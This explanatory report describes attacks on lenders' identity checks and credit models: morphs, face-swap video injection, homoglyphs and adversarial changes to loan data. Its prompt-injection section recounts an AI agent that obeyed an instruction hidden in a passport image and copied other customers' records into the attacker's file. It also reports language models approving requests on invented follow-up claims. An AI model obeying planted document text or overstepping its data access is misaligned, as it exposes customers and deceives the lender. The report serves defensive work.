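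### Impostors who resemble the victim

A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 may describe strangers paired at random, so it may understate the risk from a thief who has many stolen cards and can pick the one whose photo looks most like him. The Gurugram brothers allegedly did something similar when they picked victims who shared a first name.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) measured this effect in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, a test of commercial identity checks. Systems from 16 companies compared selfies with identity documents in tests with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that demographically similar impostors caused 11 times as many false matches on the median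 system. Only seven of the 16 systems kept these false matches to an acceptable level.

Ten systems met all of DHS's minimum requirements, and five met its stricter goals. Three wrongly rejected more than half of genuine comparisons, possibly because they were misconfigured. Some systems had failures before comparing any faces, because they could not crop the portrait from the card. For a couple of vendors, the rate of these failures differed between demographic groups.

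A lender choosing a face matcher should ask for its false match rate among people of the same sex and a similar age and ethnicity, because the overall rate includes many pairs that nobody would try to pass off as one person.

### Why a morph matches both people

A morph is a portrait that blends the faces of two or more people. If a passport office accepts a morph as an applicant's photograph, it issues a genuine passport that two people can use, and a forgery detector will find nothing wrong with the document. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni introduced this attack to the research literature in 2014 with *The Magic Passport*. Ngan and Grother add in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (2025) that fraudsters can put a morph on a fake document to defeat a remote face match.

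This works because the morph's vector can be close to both people's vectors. Suppose the vectors for two unrelated people are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. A morph whose vector lies halfway between them is 45 degrees from each, so its similarity to each is the cosine of 45 degrees, or about 0.71. Selfies vary, so suppose each person's selfie scores 0.8 against their own ordinary portrait. Each selfie would then score about 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57 against the morph, which passes at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would stop the morph, but in the earlier example it would also reject two of the five genuine applicants.

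Although real networks do not place every morph exactly halfway, Ngan and Grother describe the same pattern of high but reduced scores. A reduced score doesn't prove that a portrait is a morph, since ageing, surgery and poor pictures also lower scores. Morphs of people who look alike are harder to catch. If the two faces have a similarity of 0.3, the halfway vector has a similarity of 0.81 to each, and a human reviewer is less likely to notice anything odd.

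Better face matchers have not solved the problem of morphs. In *FATE MORPH*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares matchers at a threshold that allows one false match in 10,000 ordinary pairs, and counts a morph of two people as successful only if both match it. Five leading developers' matchers miss far fewer genuine pairs than they did seven years ago but are little or no better at rejecting morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. This is probably because a matcher that tolerates a new hairstyle or ten years of ageing also tolerates some of the difference between a person and a morph. NIST hopes that training matchers to tell twins apart will also help them reject morphs.

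A loan fraudster often doesn't need a morph, because a forged card with his own portrait will match his selfie. A morph is useful when the portrait must also resemble the victim, for example when the lender compares it with a photograph already on file. Two accomplices can also use a morph to share one genuine passport. Reading the passport's chip would not expose them, because the chip would hold the same morph.

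### Detecting morphs

A single-image detector checks the suspicious portrait for traces of blending, such as uneven skin texture or odd shapes around the irises and nostrils. A differential detector compares the portrait with a second picture known to be genuine.

Single-image detectors, like the forgery detectors that failed on unfamiliar generators, can do much worse on morphs made with software that wasn't covered in their training. In August 2025 NIST reported that the best of them could catch up to 100% of morphs when their training had included the software used, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine portraits. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate could fall well below 40%. The best differential detectors were more consistent, catching 72% to 90%. Touching up a morph, then printing and scanning it, can also remove the visible traces of morphing.

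In NIST's 2026 update, a leading differential detector caught about 72% of morphs at the same 1% false-alarm rate. If ten of 10,000 applicants submitted morphs, it would catch about seven and flag about 100 honest people. Mei Ngan of NIST suggested running such detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. This would also help establish how common morphs are, which nobody knows.

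Lenders seem well placed to use differential detectors because they already collect a selfie. But the comparison helps only if the selfie is genuine. An attacker who can inject a video made from the morph gives the detector two pictures of the same invented face.

Ngan and Grother suggest that an organisation enrolling people remotely could set its detector to catch more morphs, accepting more false alarms, and ask flagged applicants to attend in person. In-person checks would be difficult for a lender without branches. They would prefer to stop applicants from supplying their own passport photographs, but only the office that issues the passport can do that.

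### Patterned glasses

Instead of morphing the portrait on the document, an attacker can alter the live face by wearing an adversarial accessory. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues described the best-known example in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). They calculated a coloured pattern for spectacle frames, printed it and wore the frames in front of a camera. To a human observer the glasses would only have looked gaudy, but the face-recognition network failed to recognise the wearer or, in some cases, identified them as a specific other person.

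For a matcher that compares two vectors, the attacker would look for the change δ that maximises

s(f(x + δ), v), with δ = 0 outside the frames

Here x is the picture of the attacker, f is the network that produces the vector, and v is the vector for the victim's portrait. The pattern covers only a small part of the face, but the attacker can use any printable colour in it. The pattern also has to work as the head moves, so Sharif and colleagues optimised it over several pictures of the wearer.

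The researchers knew the weights of the networks they attacked, which chose from a fixed list of people instead of comparing a selfie with a document, so their success does not show how often the glasses would defeat a lender's matcher. A lender can easily block this version of the attack by asking applicants to take off their glasses.

### Passive and active liveness checks

A passive liveness check analyses a picture or video and requires nothing more from the applicant. It may look for the texture of paper, the glare of a screen or the flatness of a mask. An active check requires the applicant to do something, such as blink or turn their head, and analyses the response.

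Both kinds can turn away genuine people, and how often they do so depends heavily on the conditions in which they take the picture. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 volunteers, taken with three phone models. The vendors had set their systems to flag about 1% of genuine users. DHS considers up to 3% acceptable. Howard and colleagues judged each system by its worst result among the three phones.

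Seven of the nine systems had error rates below 3% in office lighting when a member of staff guided the volunteer. Four stayed below 3% when an app took the picture automatically, and only one did in dim light. One system flagged nobody in office lighting, but in dim light it flagged 66% of pictures from an iPhone and 4% of those from a Samsung phone. The automatic pictures also had warmer, more frontal lighting, so the app may not have caused all of the extra errors.

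These figures cover only genuine users, so a system that accepted everyone would have got a perfect score. The liveness part of the DHS rally also measured attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the limit on false alarms, but only one met the limit on missed attacks. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users.

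The six active systems had a different balance of errors, with three meeting the limit on missed attacks but only two meeting the 5% limit on false alarms. One missed no attacks but flagged about 6% of genuine users. A system from Idemia Public Security met every minimum requirement, missing 3.3% of attacks and flagging 4.8% of genuine users. At that rate, it would flag about 475 of the 9,900 honest applicants in the earlier example. The Idemia system took 23 seconds per check, compared with 2.3 seconds for Paravision's passive system.

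Average error rates can hide higher rates in particular groups. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) cites repeated findings that both face recognition and liveness checks have higher error rates for people with darker skin. It attributes the difference to training sets with too few darker-skinned people and to darker skin reflecting less light. Dim light alone caused many false alarms in the test by Howard and colleagues, so a lender should separately measure false alarms among darker-skinned applicants in poor light.

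Age may matter too. Paravision, which has a commercial interest in the finding, says DHS found higher error rates among older users on some active systems. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports a company announcement that Idemia's liveness system caught every attack in each gender, race and skin-tone group in an earlier DHS test. A system that catches attacks equally well in every group may still reject genuine users more often in some groups, so lenders need the rates of missed attacks and wrongful rejections for each group.

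### When the false video bypasses the camera

The suspects in Gujarat allegedly played animated faces on a screen in front of a real camera. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, the standards editor Kévin Carta explained that the best liveness software detects screens easily, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera and inject video instead. Injected video has no paper texture, screen glare or moiré bands for the software to detect, because nobody filmed a screen or a sheet of paper.

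A live face swap can pass both the face match and the liveness check. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes an attacker who has a document with the victim's portrait. Software uses that portrait to replace the attacker's face with the victim's in a live video. The face match succeeds because both images show the victim. If the liveness check requires a head turn, the victim's face in the video follows the attacker's movement.

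Random instructions can defeat a video recorded in advance, but not an attacker who responds live. They may still help expose a face swap, because the software makes more visible errors when a head turns or a hand covers part of the face. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this in 36 genuine sessions and 72 sessions with an injected face swap. They scored the videos with a detector not trained on either of the two face-swapping programs used.

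The detector's AUC was 0.878 while people held still and averaged 0.988 over the gestures that followed. Head turns seemed to help most, though the differences between most gestures were too uncertain to rank them. Smiles and other expressions made no clear difference.

Covering part of the face made one program's swaps harder to detect, with the AUC falling from 0.910 to 0.840. The program was run with a setting that leaves hands in front of the face untouched, which may explain the result, but Firc and colleagues did not repeat the test with the setting off. A gesture that exposed older face swaps may now be the wrong one to request.

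The attacks also took longer to complete each instruction. The median was 3.1 seconds for genuine sessions, and 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for the two programs. Classifying sessions by average response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732. Some of the delay comes from generating and transmitting the false video, so faster hardware could reduce it. A strict time limit would also probably cause trouble for applicants who move slowly.

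The complete system missed two of the 72 attacks and flagged four of the 36 genuine sessions (11%). These results come from only six people and exclude sessions that ran out of time.

Other defences check the device instead of the face. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes software that checks whether the video comes from a program instead of the physical camera. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) uses the phone's motion sensors, because a phone in somebody's hand moves slightly, while one in a stand or simulated on a computer may be unnaturally still. An attacker who controls the device might be able to fake these signals too, but would then have to make them consistent with the video.

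### The MITRE ATLAS case

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. In December 2025 it added a case in which a face-swapped video passed a mobile KYC check. Staff at iProov, which sells identity checks, carried out the attack. According to iProov (2025), they collected pictures of a victim, generated a live face swap and fed it to a financial app in place of the phone camera's output. The app's liveness check accepted the video, and the tester completed the identity check under a false identity.

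SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that this was an exercise in a test environment, so it is evidence that the attack can work but not that criminals have used it to obtain a loan. iProov's account does not name the app or give the number of failed attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

iProov calls the publication "independent, third-party validation" of the weakness. That overstates what a catalogue entry establishes. ATLAS invites outside organisations to propose case studies, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain, and iProov's announcement does not mention MITRE repeating the attack. The experiment by Firc and colleagues is better independent evidence, because two of their injected attacks got through and they reported how many did not.

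The company also argues that active liveness checks are particularly vulnerable. This is plausible for checks that only confirm the requested movement, because a live face swap copies the attacker's movements. Firc and colleagues found that gestures improved detection when software also examined the face for errors, so their results do not support abandoning active checks.

### What a certificate covers

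The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test liveness checks against presentation attacks and report their errors. Firc and colleagues point out that it does not cover attacks through a virtual camera. A vendor can therefore hold a valid certificate for a product that has never been tested against video injected this way.

A newer European specification, CEN/TS 18099, fills part of that gap. According to CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), it was published in November 2024 and covers false data that enters between the camera and the software that processes the image. Laboratories must also test whether the product accepts genuine users. The scope statement in the British edition, BSI's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, excludes presentation attacks and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms. A lender therefore needs evidence from both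 injection attack tests and presentation attack tests.

*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* reports that an updated European standard for companies that verify identities for trust services, such as electronic signatures, calls for independent testing to the newer specification, CEN/TS 18099. The testing company iBeta began offering such tests in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

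An international equivalent, ISO/IEC 25456, is due in 2027. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists it as a working draft that will give guidance on detecting injected data and planning tests. Its drafters are discussing a minimum list of injection methods, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. A common list would make certificates easier to compare, because two laboratories could otherwise test different attacks and both report a pass.

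A product that passes both kinds of test could still be vulnerable elsewhere. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) also identifies points where an intruder could replace the matching software or change its score. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 20059, covers resistance to morphs. No liveness test can reveal that a live applicant is holding a forged card with his own portrait.

The number of attacks tested also matters. If a laboratory tries 100 attacks and none succeeds, the true miss rate could still be 3%, because a product that misses 3% of attacks would stop all 100 about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A certificate also covers one version of the product with particular settings, tested against the attacks available at the time. The lender may have since loosened the threshold to reduce complaints, so it should ask which version and threshold the laboratory tested. It should also repeat the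 attacks on its own app, with the phones and lighting its customers use.

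## Names, free text and instructions hidden in documents

After a lender accepts the applicant's face and card, it still has to connect that person to the right records by comparing text, including names. The software compares the name on Ana's card with her payslip and credit file, where an impostor wants a match, and with a sanctions list or a record of past frauds, where a listed person wants to avoid one. Looser matching therefore helps the impostor but makes the listed person easier to catch.

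### How software compares names

Exact matching accepts only identical strings, so "Ana Ruiz" fails against "Ana Ruíz". Most systems also allow approximate matches. The commonest measure, edit distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer string gives a score out of 100:

similarity = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer string)

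Jaro-Winkler, another measure, gives two names a higher score when they share characters in roughly the same positions, and raises it further when the names start with the same characters. Token methods sort the words before comparing them, so "Ruiz, Ana" matches "Ana Ruiz".

Phonetic rules compare names by sound. Soundex, one of the oldest, keeps a name's first letter and replaces later consonants with digits that represent groups of similar sounds. Ruiz and the misspelling Ruis both become R200, but so do Reyes and Russo. Transliteration rules handle names from other alphabets, which can have several accepted spellings in the Latin alphabet. The Russian name Елена can appear as Elena, Yelena or Jelena.

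Suppose a watchlist contains the invented name Elena Morozova, and six applicants have similar names. The software ignores capital letters and compares names by edit distance.

| Applicant's name | Listed person? | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena Morosova | Yes | 1 | 93 |
| Yelena Morozova | Yes | 1 | 93 |
| Yelena Morosowa | Yes | 3 | 80 |
| Alena Morozova | No | 1 | 93 |
| Elena Mironova | No | 2 | 86 |
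| Irina Morozova | No | 3 | 79 |

At a threshold of 90, the software catches two of the three variants and wrongly flags Alena Morozova. At 80, it catches the third variant but also wrongly flags Elena Mironova. At 75, it wrongly flags Irina Morozova too. No threshold separates the variants from the names of other people, because a one-letter difference can be a misspelling or a different person's name.

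A date of birth would clear most of the people wrongly flagged. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a shift towards using such context, including biographical details, which older screening software could not process automatically.

### Language models as name matchers

A language model can use general knowledge that edit distance does not use, such as the fact that "Int'l" means "International". In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve staff researchers Allen and Hatfield (2025) measured how much this helps. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses in ten countries from the US Treasury's sanctions lists. They paired each with an identical copy, a plausible variant, a similar but different string, and an unrelated string, which made 2,756 pairs. GPT-4o suggested the variants and the similar but different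 strings.

One of their examples shows why conventional methods struggle. By the formula above, "NPC International" scores only 29 against "N.P.C. Int'l", the same organisation, because the names are 12 edits apart. It scores 94 against "NVC International", a different organisation, because that name is one edit away. Expanding abbreviations and removing punctuation helps, so Allen and Hatfield did both before comparing the models with the best conventional method.

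They tested a larger and a smaller language model from each of four developers. On average across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best conventional method and found about 11% more true matches. The smaller models cut false positives by 80% and found about as many matches as the larger ones. The choice of threshold also mattered less, because the language models gave most pairs a score near 0 or 100.

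The larger models took an average of 180 seconds to compare 400 pairs, while the conventional methods took about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried sending only uncertain pairs to a language model. Their system accepted exact matches and pairs with a conventional score above 98, and rejected pairs below 45. This cut the time by 45% with no loss of accuracy. They suggest that lenders could use language models more extensively than payment processors, which need an answer almost immediately.

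The test left out personal names, which make up most of what a consumer lender screens. Allen and Hatfield excluded them because the sanctions lists contain many phonetic transliterations, which they did not set out to study. All ten countries in the test mainly use the Latin alphabet, whereas the most common original languages on the lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The variants imitated ordinary spelling differences, not deliberate attempts to avoid a match. The 92% figure is good evidence for screening small-business borrowers in those countries, but it provides little evidence about screening individuals, such as Elena Morozova, whose names may be transliterated in several ways.

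### Text that looks identical but is encoded differently

Computers store each character as a number. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different numbers, though most fonts draw them the same way. If both a's in "Ana Ruiz" were Cyrillic when the name reached the lender, a person would still read "Ana Ruiz", but an edit-distance comparison would count two substitutions in eight characters and give a score of 75. These look-alikes, called homoglyphs, help an applicant avoid a match with a watchlist or an earlier application, but they don't help an impostor, who needs the names to agree.

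*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) examines homoglyphs and three other ways of changing stored text without visibly changing how it looks on screen. Invisible characters take up no space, direction controls display characters in a different order from the stored order, and deletion controls hide characters that the software still processes. In one example, a person would read an instruction to send money to account 1234, but a translation system returned account 4321.

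Researchers attacked eight language systems, using an automated search that needed only the systems' outputs. On a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, they got the answer they wanted up to 80.0% of the time with five changes. Hiding the model's probabilities from them only lowered this rate to 79.6%. Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, perhaps because the software that prepares the models' input removes those characters.

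Those models are old, but the weakness has not disappeared. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that replacing 20% of the characters with look-alikes cut one classifier's detection rate for machine-written text from 100% to 59%. Current chatbots recognise many look-alikes, but *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes a look-alike for the digit 7 that people can read easily but most popular models did not recognise.

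The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) describes how to find such pairs. Software removes the invisible characters from each string and replaces every remaining character with a standard representative of its look-alike group. If the results are identical, the original strings are confusable. A second check looks for strings that mix alphabets, such as a Latin name with one Cyrillic letter. It misses words written entirely in Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones. Searching for every string with a possible look-alike in another alphabet would flag many legitimate strings, according to the standard. Some invisible characters are necessary for correct spelling in Persian and Sinhala, so a lender that rejected all invisible characters would turn away honest customers.

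How the text arrives determines whether these differences reach the lender's software. A scan or photograph contains only pixels, so OCR has to infer the characters and usually outputs common ones. When Boucher and colleagues turned altered text into an image and read it back with OCR, this removed every invisible, reordered and deleted character and most homoglyphs. But OCR errors also lowered the quality of translations of unaltered text by 6.2%.

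A web form normally passes on the characters themselves, so the differences survive unless the lender cleans the text. Text messages can preserve them too. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact and displayed identically on Android phones and iPhones. With a PDF such as Ana's payslip, the result depends on how the software reads it. Copying the stored text keeps the original encoding, but turning the page into an image first removes most of the differences.

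### Rewording that keeps the meaning

Text can also mislead a model without any unusual characters. A rewording attack looks for a new text x′ that means the same as the original x but gets a different answer from the model f:

f(x′) ≠ f(x), with sim(x, x′) ≥ σ

Here sim is an automated measure of similarity in meaning, and σ is the lowest similarity the attacker allows. The attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as they could a pixel, so they have to try replacing whole words. Later attacks followed the method of TextFooler, a 2019 program that found the words that most affected a classifier's answer and replaced them with synonyms until the answer changed.

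Later programs used language models to choose words that fit the sentence. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes how attacks then moved on to rewriting whole sentences, some of them against models that classify financial text as positive or negative. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) applies the same idea to language models used as classifiers and counts an attack as successful only if the sentence keeps its meaning.

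That condition is hard to check in a loan application. "I lost my job in March" and "I left my job in March" differ by one word, and an automated measure may rate them as nearly equivalent. But a lender would read the first as a dismissal and may read the second as a choice. If Ana was dismissed, the second version could mislead a human reader too, so it would no longer be an adversarial example.

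### Whether better writing gets a loan approved

Credit models have used borrowers' writing for years. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that predicted default partly from the share of misspelt words in a borrower's loan description. An applicant who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling weakens that signal without making a false statement.

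Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT analyse and rewrite loan officers' notes on 2,460 small-business loans from a Chinese bank. In most cases, the rewritten notes predicted default better than the originals. This suggests that clearer text can help a lender, but only 60 borrowers defaulted, and borrowers could not influence the rewriting.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an applicant's style affects loan decisions by seven language models, using 2,500 synthetic applications. For each feature of style, another model wrote one version of the application that emphasised it and one that removed it, while trying to change nothing else. A formal tone raised the approval rate by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points in two versions of Google's Gemma 3. Signs of proficiency in English raised it by 2.1 to 4.8 points in three models. For the remaining models,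 the researchers either found no significant effect or did not test the feature.

These features rarely appeared in the models' explanations of their decisions, so a reviewer who read only the explanations would probably miss the effect. A lender can test for this by submitting the same finances in plain and polished prose and counting how often the decision changes.

A false claim, by contrast, is misreporting however well the applicant writes it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, compared the two kinds of persuasion in models that approve or deny customer requests. They wrote 130 requests in insurance, retail, university administration and retail banking, but none in lending. Each request lacked one required piece of evidence, so the written rules clearly called for a denial. The models received a sheet of verified facts and a customer's note labelled as unverified.

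Arguments, emotional appeals and insults without new facts raised wrongful approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points. A single invented fact that supplied the missing information raised them by 5.7 to 22.1 points when the models answered without first reasoning step by step. The design favoured the invented fact because each request lacked only one item needed for approval. In a borderline loan application with no clear rule, style might matter more, which would fit the results of Arcuschin and colleagues.

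The timing of a false claim also mattered. After a denial, Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning approved 22.4% of the requests when the customer sent the invented fact as a follow-up. It approved only 3.0% when the same words came with a fresh copy of the request. In one case the customer claimed to have attached a receipt, and the model approved the request although there was no receipt. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model tested, approved none of the 130 requests in any version it received.

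Telling the models that everything the customer writes is unverified kept wrongful approvals of follow-ups to 5.2% or less in three of the four model families that accepted some false claims. But it also made Haiku refuse more requests where the verified facts confirmed the missing item. A lender could use ordinary software, rather than the model's judgement, to check whether the receipt or payslip has arrived. The applicant's statement could then prompt a request for evidence without being treated as evidence itself.

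### Why a document can give a model orders

Unlike a customer's note, which is supposed to influence the decision, a passport is not supposed to tell the lender's software what to do. But a language model receives both the lender's request to extract the name and date of birth and the words on the page as tokens. Developers can label the document as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. This makes the model less likely to follow them, but there is still no fixed barrier between the two kinds of text. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker places the instruction in material that the model will read later.

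OCR removes most look-alike characters, but an accurate OCR system will still transcribe a hidden instruction because it consists of ordinary words, perhaps too small or faint for a person to notice.

The possible damage depends on what the model can do besides answer:

| What the model can do | What a hidden instruction could achieve |
|---|---|
| Return details from one document | False details in the attacker's own application |
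| Also read other customers' records | Disclosure of their data, if the attacker can see the output |
| Also change other customers' records | False or deleted data in their files |

At a San Francisco conference in March 2026, the security company TrendAI (2026) demonstrated an attack that disclosed other customers' data. The researchers built the target system themselves to imitate a KYC check, according to TrendAI's full account, *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*. The company's announcement describes a "real-world stack", which could suggest that it attacked a bank.

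In their system, a customer uploaded a picture of a passport and OCR turned it into text. An AI agent, a language model that can use other software, then extracted the fields and saved them in a database. A web page showed the customer the saved details to confirm. The researchers hid an instruction in the passport image. The agent followed it, looked up other customers' passport details and copied them into the attacker's record, and the confirmation page displayed them.

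The customer had no direct access to the database, but the agent could read and change all of it. TrendAI identifies this difference in permissions as the root cause. Biometric Update's *KYC in the age of LLMs* calls it a "confused deputy" problem, the established term for when someone without authority gets a program to misuse the authority it has.

The researchers also tried 200 different hidden texts on each of 13 models, for 2,600 runs. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in response to at least one text. The weakness is therefore widespread, but these results do not show how likely a single attempt is to succeed, or whether any lender runs a system like this one. TrendAI says the method would also work with payslips and tax returns, which it did not test in this experiment.

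### Treating document text as data

Some hidden instructions may fail on newer models. A lender cannot test every possible wording, but it can limit what happens when one works. *The New KYC Threat Model*, by Incode, which sells identity checks, places the attack between text extraction and the agent that acts on the result, and that is a sensible place to divide the system.

The model that reads the document should receive only that document and return a fixed set of fields. It needs no database password and no tools. Ordinary software can then check that the date of birth is a date and that the issuing authority appears on a list of real ones. The same software should save the result under the current application number, taking that number from the login session and not from the model. The database should block this software from opening another customer's record.

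Fixed fields are not enough without the limits on access. TrendAI warns that the attack can succeed even with a strict output format, and a free-text field can hold someone else's passport number. The lender also has to treat the extracted text as untrusted after saving it, because a customer-service agent with wider permissions could later read the hidden instruction and follow it.

Even with these limits, a hidden instruction could make the reader report Ana's net pay as 8,310 euros. But the false figure would stay in her own application, and the lender could check it like any income an applicant typed in.

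## Misreported figures and the credit score

Once a false income of 8,310 euros reaches the credit-scoring model, it has the same effect on the score whether Ana typed it, forged a document showing it or tricked a document reader into returning it. Her gain depends on how much each figure affects the score and how far she can misstate it before somebody questions it.

### How tables differ from images

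An attacker who alters an image can spread the change over thousands of interchangeable pixels, but a loan application might have only 20 fields, each with its own meaning and limits. The loan's purpose has to come from a list, for instance, and the applicant's age has to be plausible. Applicants also can't alter some facts, such as missed payments on file at a credit bureau. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) therefore let their attacks change a borrower's income, debt ratio, card balances and stated purpose, but not the credit history or the lending platform's own rating.

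Fields also depend on one another. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* (2025), which deals with card fraud, points out that attackers alter raw data while the model works with features calculated from it. Ana can enter a false income, but the lender's software calculates her debt ratio from it.

Such links can hinder an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff, Kukla and colleagues, 2025) studies struggling companies that falsify their accounts. These companies have to meet two conflicting goals, and existing attack methods failed on this data. Raff and colleagues then designed an attack for this situation, so conflicting goals may only delay an attacker.

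### The cheapest plausible change

For a table, an attack is the cheapest plausible change that carries an application across the approval threshold. If p(x) is the estimated risk of default for application x and T is the lender's limit, the attacker looks for the x′ that minimises

c(x, x′), with p(x′) ≤ T and x′ ∈ A

Here c measures the money, effort and risk of getting caught that the change involves, and A is the set of applications the lender would find believable.

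Suppose Ana applies to a lender that refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 25%. Its model uses two inputs, both scaled from 0 to 1:

log-odds of default = −1.2 + 3.0 × debt ratio − 2.0 × income

Log-odds of z correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Ana earns 2,310 euros a month, which is 0.30 on a scale where 7,700 euros is 1, and repayments on her existing debts take 35% of her income. Her log-odds are −1.2 + 1.05 − 0.60 = −0.75, which is a risk of 32%, so the lender refuses her. If she instead reports repayments of 25% of her income and earnings of 3,080 euros a month (0.40 on the scale), her log-odds fall to −1.25 and her risk to 22%, and the lender approves her. About 70% of that change in both figures would have been enough to get her approved.

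A change of 2/255 to every pixel was more than enough to defeat the toy forgery detector. Changing Ana's two fields by the same fraction of their ranges would lower her log-odds by only 0.04 and her risk from 32.1% to 31.2%. To get the loan, she has to change each field by nearly a tenth of its range, and a tenth of the income range is 770 euros a month. The false figures can be plausible, but anyone comparing the form with her payslip would see the difference.

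A more accurate model would not catch this lie, because an applicant who really earned 3,080 euros and spent a quarter of it on debts might well have a 22% risk.

Linked fields can also help an applicant who lies. Ana's repayments come to about 809 euros a month. If she claims to earn 3,080 euros and the software recalculates her ratio of repayments to income, the ratio drops to 0.26 without a second lie. Her estimated risk is then 23%, and she is approved. With the old ratio it would be 28%, and she would still be refused. When the software recalculates the ratio, she has to claim an income of at least about 2,870 euros to be approved, which is 560 more than she earns.

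Some fields in a loan application are much harder to change than others, and a single distance measure can't capture these differences. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) groups fields by the effort needed to change them and treats the size of the loan as the attacker's gain. An applicant can easily change an email address or the hour of applying. Transferring a car into the applicant's name for a few weeks takes more effort. Applicants can even raise a score from an outside agency by "piggybacking", which means joining the account of someone with better credit. The study assumes that each round of piggybacking halves the distance to a perfect score of 1, so 0.4 becomes 0.7 and then 0.85.

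### LowProFool and the fields that experts ignore

Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, had already shown that small changes in what borrowers report could alter a model's loan grades. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, then proposed an early definition of an imperceptible change to a table. They reasoned that an expert studies the income closely and barely looks at minor fields, so an attacker should make the changes there. In their illustration, the applicant leaves the salary alone and alters the number of pets. They measure how noticeable a change is by

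d(r) = ‖v ⊙ r‖

where r lists the change to each field, v lists the importance an expert would give each field, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A change of 0.4 in a field with importance 0.1 counts as 0.04, while a change of 0.1 in a field with importance 0.8 counts as 0.08. The first change is four times as large but half as noticeable.

Their attack, LowProFool, follows the gradient to minimise

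L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖

The loss L is low when the model outputs t, the answer the attacker wants, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises noticeable changes. If a field's value leaves the range found in the data, the search resets it to the nearest limit of that range.

Ballet and colleagues attacked neural networks trained on four public credit datasets, using 250 test applications from each. LowProFool changed the decision in 85.6% to 96.8% of cases. DeepFool, which seeks the smallest change that will alter the decision, regardless of which fields it affects, succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's, but less noticeable by the weighted measure on all four datasets. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every field by the same amount, never succeeded on two of the datasets and had a success rate of at most 58.8%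 on the others.

No expert looked at the altered applications, and the importance of each field was the strength of its correlation with the outcome. The attack could also change facts that no applicant controls, and it treated whole numbers as continuous, so an application might list 1.4 earlier loans. On the Australian dataset, the average weighted change was about four times the distance between an application and its nearest real neighbour, which seems too large to call imperceptible.

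The definition is still useful to a lender. Ballet and colleagues think these attacks exist because the model and the expert weigh fields differently. A lender can look for such differences by listing the fields that move its score most and noting who verifies each one. If nobody verifies a field that strongly affects the score, the lender should start verifying it or reduce its effect.

### Attacks on loan descriptions and borrower data

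In *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring* (2026, first published online in 2025), Schwab and Kriebel tested credit models that read borrowers' loan descriptions, using data from peer-to-peer loans, in which individuals lend to one another through a platform. Small changes that kept a description's meaning could substantially alter the model's output. These altered descriptions are adversarial examples, unlike Ana's false income.

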